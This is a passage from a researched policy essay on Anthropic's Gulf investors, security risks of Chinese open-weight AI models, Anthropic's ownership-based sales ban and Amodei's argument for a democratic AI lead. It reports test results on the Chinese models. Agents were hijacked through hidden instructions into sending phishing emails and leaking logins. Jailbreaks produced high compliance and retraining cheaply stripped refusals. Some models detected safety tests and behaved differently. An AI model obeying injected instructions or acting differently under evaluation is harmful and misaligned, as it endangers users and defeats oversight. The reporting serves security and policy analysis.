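Zvi Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also counted about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, so the cash is less excessive than it looks. Still, Anthropic had so many willing investors that it could probably have replaced both Gulf funds by 2026. It accepted their money in funding rounds where the memo's main justification largely no longer applied.

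The point about competitors has held up better. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, and the Qatari fund has invested in xAI. If Anthropic had refused their money, Gulf governments would still have owned part of the American AI industry. An agreement among all the leading developers might have kept them out, but there was none.

### What a passive investor can influence

MGX has almost no formal power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board. MGX's holding also appears to be small. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had made $20 billion on Anthropic by the time of Anthropic's stock market debut,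 when the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. That suggests a stake of a little over 1%, if MGX has not sold any shares.

Amodei worried more about influence that doesn't depend on votes. He wrote that an investor who might contribute to the next round has some soft power, because the company will hesitate to offend it. He also expected that the largest investments might be hard to get without other concessions. Selling shares to the public has reduced this pressure, since Anthropic can now raise money from anyone with a brokerage account. But its computing commitments are so large that it may still want the goodwill of the few funds that can invest very large sums.

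No public evidence so far shows that a Gulf investor has changed an Anthropic policy. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that a policy paper the company published in May warned of authoritarian AI and focused on China, but did not mention the company's Emirati shareholder. That omission is convenient for Anthropic, but the company was already focused on China before it had Gulf investors.

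A better test is whether Anthropic still opposes large AI training clusters in the Middle East, a position Amodei reaffirmed in the memo. The July 2026 rule lets eight American companies, including OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence. Anthropic's absence is consistent with it having kept its position, although it may simply not have applied.

The memo makes the 2024 decision harder to explain. FTX's shares had no voting rights, so a Saudi buyer would also have been a passive investor. If such investors are safe enough now, the national security case against the Saudis must have rested on soft power or on something particular to Saudi Arabia. Anthropic has not publicly said which.

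### What the rulers gain

Amodei conceded that the investments would enrich dictators, and they have. A gain of $20 billion is very large for MGX, which aims to manage a little over $100 billion, but it is only about 0.4% of the more than $5 trillion in Gulf sovereign wealth funds. Abu Dhabi could already afford all the surveillance it wanted, so the extra money probably makes little difference to how many dissidents it can watch. MGX would also have earned something by investing elsewhere, so only the difference is due to Anthropic. Private investors in the Gulf have done well too. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, bought $50 million of FTX's shares in Anthropic and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

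Selling AI services to the same people may matter more. The Intercept found internet records indicating that both G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. It also cites an engineer who worked at G42 and told WIRED that AI analysed all voice, video and text chats on ToTok, a messaging app linked to the company, for anything the government considered suspicious. A capable language model would be useful for this. After the memo leaked, Anthropic told Benzinga, a financial news site, that it serves the Middle East commercially in line with its usage policy. How much this policy protects against misuse depends on whether Anthropic can detect a violation by a customer with good reason to hide it.

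### Whether anyone paid a price

The leak brought Anthropic bad press, including Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. Amodei had expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them in the memo as a communications problem. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake makes the company's case against authoritarianism look cynical. A person can consistently let a government profit from AI and oppose that government controlling the technology, but much of Anthropic's public language suggests a broader principle.

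No public evidence shows that Anthropic lost staff, customers or political support because of the criticism. Fortune reports that Anthropic's customer base grew rapidly over the period and that businesses favour it partly for its attention to safety. Gulf money may still have done harm, because a very good product could hide the loss of some customers. One Anthropic researcher left partly over the company's policy on China, but nobody has publicly documented a resignation over the Gulf investors. The leak may mean that at least one employee objected.

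Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing about a possible political backlash. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, ties that warning to the company's views on AI safety. The administration loosened the rules for the UAE despite objections in Congress to the Gulf chip deals.

The closest thing to a measured cost of taking Gulf money comes from October 2018. SoftBank, a Japanese company whose technology fund had raised almost half its money from the PIF, lost about 7% of its market value in one day as investors worried about its Saudi ties. But technology shares were falling generally at the time, and some of those investors may have feared that the Saudi money would stop.

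## Chinese models used abroad

Airbnb's customer-service assistant runs on Qwen, a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but Airbnb has never paid Alibaba for it. Qwen is open-weight, so Airbnb could download it, adapt it and run it on servers in the United States. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes GLM) also publish their models' weights.

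Critics of using Chinese models abroad argue that the models carry Chinese state censorship, that they are less secure than American ones, and that using them gives Beijing data or leverage. The evidence of censorship is fairly good. Some of the models are less secure than American ones, and whether Beijing gains data or leverage depends mostly on who runs the model.

Many of the tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so its work has a political purpose. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". Some of CAISI's later results are favorable to Chinese developers, which makes it easier to trust.

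### Censorship and official narratives

For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

A Chinese model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, using over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, in which answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Both findings may be right, because CAISI usually tests downloaded weights, while a chatbot runs on its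 developer's servers, where extra filters can block a question, a search result or a finished answer.

*Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) tested five Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes, and counted 60% of the answers as failures. One of the claims, that Taiwan is part of China, is a disputed political position, so the 60% mixes factual errors with Beijing's opinions. Other answers from Chinese models are plainly false. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a post by AI safety researchers, quotes a Qwen model calling the Uyghur issue in Xinjiang "an outright lie by people with bad intentions".

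The training also affects answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* asked models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities outside China. Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers did not mention the country in question at all.

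Developers who build on these models can remove some of the censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model, distilled from it, that acknowledged the camps. By contrast, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers in its tests struggled to remove official guidance from Chinese models. The results may differ because of the method used. A distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collects, which may include nothing about Xinjiang, while a developer who adapts the original weights starts with everything the model has already learned.

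This hardly matters for a company that summarises calls about late refunds. It matters more for a news search tool or a homework helper, especially if users don't know that a Chinese model wrote the answer.

### Hijacked agents and weak code

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which can take actions such as reading email and running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

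CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a very different result nine months later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked the model. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was therefore a fault of particular models, and other Chinese developers could avoid it.

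The remaining gap may be partly due to CAISI's method. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on and the Chinese models without any. This is realistic, because a company that downloads a model has to add its own protections, but part of the gap is therefore fixable.

A more alarming possibility is that a Chinese model writes worse code for people Beijing dislikes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of this by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 with 121 different descriptions of the customer, and ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model graded them. In a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

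R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. R1 gave only 250 answers for each description of the customer, so chance could easily move each rate by five percentage points. Among 121 such rates, a few will also be unusually high by chance. The finding is more convincing because CrowdStrike saw a similar effect for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

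R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It thinks training the model to follow the party's values may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which affected its code as a side effect.

An ordinary business would rarely trigger this behavior, but a group of Uyghur exiles might. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike gave R1 a prompt about Uyghurs that asked for a web app with user accounts, and R1 left the administrator's page and the users' data open to anyone. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws. If exiles used such an app, the government they had fled could easily identify them.

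All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models can recognise a safety test and change their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Non-Chinese models have this problem too.

### Hacking tools that anyone can download

A model can also endanger people who never use it by helping criminals break into their computers. In July 2026, CAISI tested how well models could build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21%, below two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (41%) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (57%). But anyone could download GLM-5.2, while Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

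Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

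Stronger refusals would not have helped for long, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports an estimate from congressional investigators that retraining GLM-5.3 this way cost $4,400 and cut its refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as easy to misuse.

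The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points to signs of misuse in South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Other Chinese developers' models could also help such attackers. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on preliminary hacking tests, and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

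### What a downloaded model can send home

A model's weights can't open a network connection by themselves. Whoever runs the model decides which programs it can use and which computers it can reach. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, a guest's complaint goes to those servers and not to Alibaba. Even the two congressional committees that investigated Airbnb accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

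Some risk remains if the model works as an agent with internet access. An attacker could hijack it and make it send out files, or its developer could have trained it to do so in rare circumstances. The model could also write code with a weakness that someone exploits later. Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported a downloaded model sending data to its developer, but a rare trigger would be hard to find by testing. A company can prevent most of this by disconnecting the model from the internet and having people review the code it writes. IANS describes a Chinese military project that required an isolated network for the models it would use from four Chinese companies.

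DeepSeek's own app and website are much riskier, because everything a user types goes to the company. A House committee called them a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" in April 2025, CyberScoop reported. Poor security adds to the danger. VentureBeat lists earlier security problems that include an exposed database and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. American chatbot companies also store conversations, and American courts can order them to hand some over, though the companies can contest these orders.

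### Dependence and the House chairmen's report

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, worry about dependence on Chinese models as well as about data. In November 2026 they published the results of a seven-month investigation, in which they compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment spread through the United States because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

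The chairmen name three American companies as examples:

- Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another adapted version of Qwen summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it.

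Bot Mutiny read about 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three had broken a law. The chairmen also write that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the past year. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since one company can serve millions of people from a single download.

DoorDash's experience weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending crews to thousands of sites. A company that knows which model it is running can usually replace it, although the chairmen are right that adapted copies of a model are harder to trace than radio equipment.

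Beijing can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, but it could withhold the next version. The chairmen write that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that lost access to new versions would fall behind gradually, so it would have time to find another supplier. Customers who rent access to a closed American model have less protection, because its provider can cut them off at once.

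The chairmen make 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal bans. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers could have learned about Moonshot from such a list at little cost, and it would help even buyers who don't mind using a Chinese model. The chairmen also want better American open-weight models, which would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could also download any that were good at hacking.

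All these proposals classify models by where their developers are based. They would not restrict an engineer of Chinese descent at an American company, so the charge of racial motivation has less force here than it would against a rule about staff. Chinese experts cited in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objected instead that the inquiry was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. It probably would raise costs, since companies chose these models partly because they were cheap. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, sees this as the problem. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will always ignore security to save money.

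### The dispute over distillation

American officials also argue that Chinese developers built these models partly by copying American ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

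China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It argued that distillation is common practice, that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that Washington wants to protect a monopoly. It also threatened countermeasures. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

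The ministry's comparison leaves out that Moonshot published its weights so that others could build on them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their closed models to build competitors. The ministry's legal argument is stronger than its factual one, because breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily a crime.

The agencies made at least one mistake. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 didn't come out until that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later models, but it can't have used them for the original R1. The error makes the details less reliable, but it doesn't show that the campaigns never happened.

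The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, a claim that is harder to judge. DeepSeek initially trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, although good examples of reasoning can have a large effect late in training. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers would fall further behind once American companies blocked distillation, but the effect would be smaller if distillation is only a useful supplement. Some American firms openly sell training data to Chinese laboratories, a business worth about $500 million a year according to a Forbes report that the House chairmen cite.

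### A paid campaign about Chinese AI

Some public warnings about Chinese AI are advertisements. In May 2026, WIRED's Taylor Lorenz reported in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* that a group called Build American AI was paying influencers. One of them, Melissa Strahle, told her 1.4 million followers that the country needed to invest in American-made AI. She labelled the post an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it.

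Later videos were to be about China, and *The Influence Machine* reports that a marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 a video and supplied sample scripts about China stealing American jobs. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include people affiliated with OpenAI and the data company Palantir. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) says its wider aim is to get the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate AI.

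The influencers make these claims because they are paid to, but the claims may still be true. A warning that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to a Chinese company would be correct whoever paid for it, while the same warning about Airbnb's assistant would be mostly wrong. Airbnb's assistant would also replace just as many support workers if it ran on an American model.

Viewers should still give a paid warning less weight than an independent one, because the influencer would have been paid to make it even if the evidence were weak. A sponsor can also leave out inconvenient facts, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Viewers can't allow for this if they don't know who the sponsor is. The scripts are vague about who "China" is, so a viewer who hears that China is stealing jobs may well think of Chinese people.

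## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, and the researcher who left

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses it. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it can turn customers away. Its terms of service excluded China, but Chinese companies got around this by signing up through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a statement of 4 September, extended the ban to those subsidiaries.

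The rule bars any company whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the company operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country. Besides China, the excluded countries include Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect. An expert quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called the rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

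Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns 60% of a Japanese start-up. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company only 36% of the start-up, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. The start-up would probably fall under the broader wording about control, though Anthropic does not explain in the statement how it treats such chains.

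Anthropic's main reason for the ban was that governments like China's can legally compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services. It argued that a company would find these demands hard to resist wherever it operated and whatever its staff wanted. It feared that such companies would use Claude to build products for foreign armed forces, or distil it to improve their own models. Anthropic added that they could then compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies, a concern that is commercial as well as security-related.

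The argument about compulsion would also apply to an Emirati state company. The UAE scores only slightly better than China on V-Dem's index, yet Anthropic sells its services there and has taken money from Gulf state funds. China differs mainly in that its companies build frontier models and its government is a military rival of the United States.

### Ownership and nationality

Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) summarises the written rules as barring people who are physically in an excluded country, companies registered there and their employees abroad, and companies in which people or organisations from there hold a controlling stake. Ancestry is not a criterion. A Chinese citizen working in Paris for a French company may therefore use Claude, but a French citizen working there for a company registered in Beijing may not.

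Anthropic may be stricter in practice. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes users who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport for an identity check. One was living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and others were in Georgia and Armenia. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users kept their access after showing a Chinese passport, while another passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November.

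Anthropic had not commented on the Russian complaints, and the users' posts aren't enough to establish what triggered each ban. Some of the users may have used Claude from Russia earlier. But if holding a Russian passport is enough to get someone banned, Anthropic is excluding people by nationality, quite possibly including some who left Russia because of its government.

### How well the ban works

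Large Chinese companies kept getting around the ban. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, had used workarounds to access Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also names ByteDance, and lists overseas entities and cloud services among the routes. Anthropic responded by doing more to detect such access. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that in mid-June Anthropic had already accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude on a massive scale.

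*Claude封号简史*, TMTPost's Chinese-language history of Claude account bans, cites Anthropic's stock market filing in reporting that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom Anthropic later found in breach of its policies or commercial terms. That is $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion out of about $33 billion. In 2025, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would cost the company only in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one covers every kind of breach in every country and Anthropic grew enormously in between. TMTPost thinks Chinese users account for a considerable part of the larger figure but has no breakdown.

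### The argument for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei has explained the thinking behind such restrictions in two long essays. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually its rivals would do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, returned to the subject in January 2026, four months after the ownership rule. His case comes down to four claims:

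1. Very capable AI may give lasting power to whoever gets it first.
2. Authoritarian governments would use that power worse than democracies would.
3. Restrictions, above all on chips, can slow those governments down.
4. Democracies are trustworthy enough to hold the lead.

A person could accept any three of these and still reject the conclusion.

### Lasting power, and losing control of it

Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms leading human experts. Whoever builds this first might keep pulling ahead, because each generation of AI can help design the next. Such AI could also make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow. A ruler today needs soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse inhumane orders. A ruler with autonomous drones and AI that reads everyone's messages would need far fewer of them.

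Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect other countries. AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He concedes that this may be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

All of this assumes that somebody controls the AI. If a model pursues its own goals and its developers can't stop it, it matters little whether they work in San Francisco or Hangzhou. A country that hurried to finish first would only make the disaster happen sooner.

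Amodei takes this danger seriously, but argues that keeping chips from autocracies would give democracies a "buffer" of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. He thinks democracies can't simply stop, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement.

The buffer is useful only if the leading companies use it to work on safety. An American company that slows down will lose ground to other American companies long before China catches up. Amodei wants laws that apply to all of them, but he says American policymakers have largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation. A government that adopted the part of his plan about China but not the part about caution could make losing control of AI more likely.

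It is also unclear how hard China is trying to build such a system. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks. The plan is about using AI in industry. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI only cautiously, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power, which a state project of this kind would require.

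Some Chinese companies' ambitions go beyond these plans. Tencent's chief AI scientist, who came from OpenAI, wants to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward US path on AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The government could also change its mind once it sees what the technology can do. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that China is already in an all-out race, but doesn't rule out a later one.

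### What China would do with the power

Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party more than any other actor because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He denies acting out of animus towards China. He thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims, and notes that they have no say in their government's actions.

The part of this claim about repression at home is well supported, since the Chinese government has already used AI surveillance against Uyghurs. Critics mainly dispute the fear that China would use AI to dominate other countries. China has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea. The United States has alliances across Europe and Asia and hundreds of foreign bases. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and it has shown much less interest than the United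 States or the Soviet Union in spreading its form of government.

China's record closer to home is more worrying. Between 1950 and 1979 it fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, and it has never ruled out using force to take Taiwan. For most of its modern history it lacked the ships and aircraft to fight far away, so its restraint far from home is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. The United States looked harmless to most of the world in 1895, but three years later it went to war with Spain and took the Philippines.

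This reply is based on how powerful countries tend to behave, and would apply to an American lead too. It doesn't show that China is planning to dominate anyone.

The entente strategy could give China a reason to race. A Chinese official who read *Machines of Loving Grace* would learn that a prominent American wants a coalition to gain military superiority over China and then use it to set terms. The official would want powerful AI for defence even if his government had no aggressive plans. A public plan to isolate China probably makes it want AI more, even if, as Amodei could answer, China would want it anyway for its economic and military value.

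### Whether restrictions slow China

The best evidence that restrictions work concerns chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a think tank, the Institute for Progress, which projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to 10 times as much, and large legal sales of good American chips would cut it to about twice as much. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years.

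Anthropic's ownership rule doesn't withhold any chips, so these figures are no evidence for it. The rule could slow Chinese developers by depriving their programmers of a good tool and by making distillation harder. Both effects depend on keeping the customers out, which Anthropic has struggled to do. Chinese programmers can also use Chinese models, which are now good enough that the American company behind Cursor built its own coding model on one.

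Restrictions can also push other customers towards China. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. The US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting off foreigners only drew the world's attention to China's open models. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but a German company that lost a supplier for nearly three weeks now has a good reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model in reserve.

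### Racing and accidents

A developer afraid of losing a race may skip tests or release a model before it understands the results. Astral Codex Ten replies that safety and speed hardly conflict, because the safety rules that legislators have seriously considered are cheap to follow. It estimates that a large company might spend $25 million testing whether a model could help with mass-casualty attacks, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a GPT-6 generation model. People at AI laboratories suggested that 1% was fairer once staff time and delay were included, and a later round of rules might add another 1%. A tenfold lead would then shrink to about 9.8-fold (10 ÷ 1.02). Selling advanced chips to China would reduce the United States' lead far more.

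The training cost in this calculation was a forecast. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the tests would cost only 1% of it.

The calculation covers the price of looking for problems but leaves out the time needed to fix them. Suppose a test showed that a model was deceiving its developers, and they needed six months to find out why. The delay would use up a quarter to half of a one-to-two-year lead. A company that believed in the race would be under great pressure to release the model anyway.

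Talk of a race may also make it harder to agree on precautions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance, made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Astral Codex Ten supports chip controls but says that visible American attention to safety could strengthen their position.

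### Whether democracies deserve the lead

Amodei does not fully trust democracies. He ranks those with strong AI industries second on his list of dangers, ahead of non-democratic countries that host large data centres and ahead of AI companies like his own. Democracies have laws against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens. Large-scale abuses have also required many people to cooperate, some of whom might refuse, and AI could make their cooperation unnecessary.

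He thinks, for example, that the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal to the government. He therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence except in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would completely forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

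These safeguards depend on checks on the president, which V-Dem found had weakened sharply in 2025. If a lead in AI lasts, that would make an American lead dangerous as well as a Chinese one, because a future president who ignored the courts would inherit it.

Foreigners would have less protection than Americans. Amodei's strict prohibition covers domestic surveillance, so it would not stop the United States from watching everyone in Brazil. He also calls for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, including some large-scale surveillance, but a taboo is much weaker than a constitution. The June order is also discouraging for allies because it covered all foreign nationals, treating British and Japanese users the same as Chinese ones, even though Amodei's strategy depends on sharing AI's benefits with friendly countries.

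His defenders can answer that the choice is between flawed governments. The United States still scores far higher than China on V-Dem's index, even after its recent decline, and Americans can still vote a president out. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to want the United States so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. A lead shared among several democracies would be safer in that respect.

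### Who gains from the argument

AI companies have used the threat of China to ask for money and lighter regulation. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. The article also names Amodei as a key promoter of the story of an AI race with China. Quartz described his 2026 essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which makes its criticism of Amodei a little more credible.

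However, companies with different interests use the same story to support opposite policies. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His position loses Anthropic some customers. The company had just raised $13 billion and could afford to lose a few hundred million, and the ownership rule also helps protect Claude from competitors who would copy it. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have banned the subsidiaries.

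Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate some claims, such as how close China is and how badly China wants to win. That is a reason to check those claims, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Yao Shunyu's resignation

A researcher named Yao Shunyu resigned fifteen days after Anthropic announced the ownership rule. He had trained as a theoretical physicist at Tsinghua and Stanford and joined the company on 1 October 2024. On his home page, Yao describes his work there on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Some of that work went into the coding abilities of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

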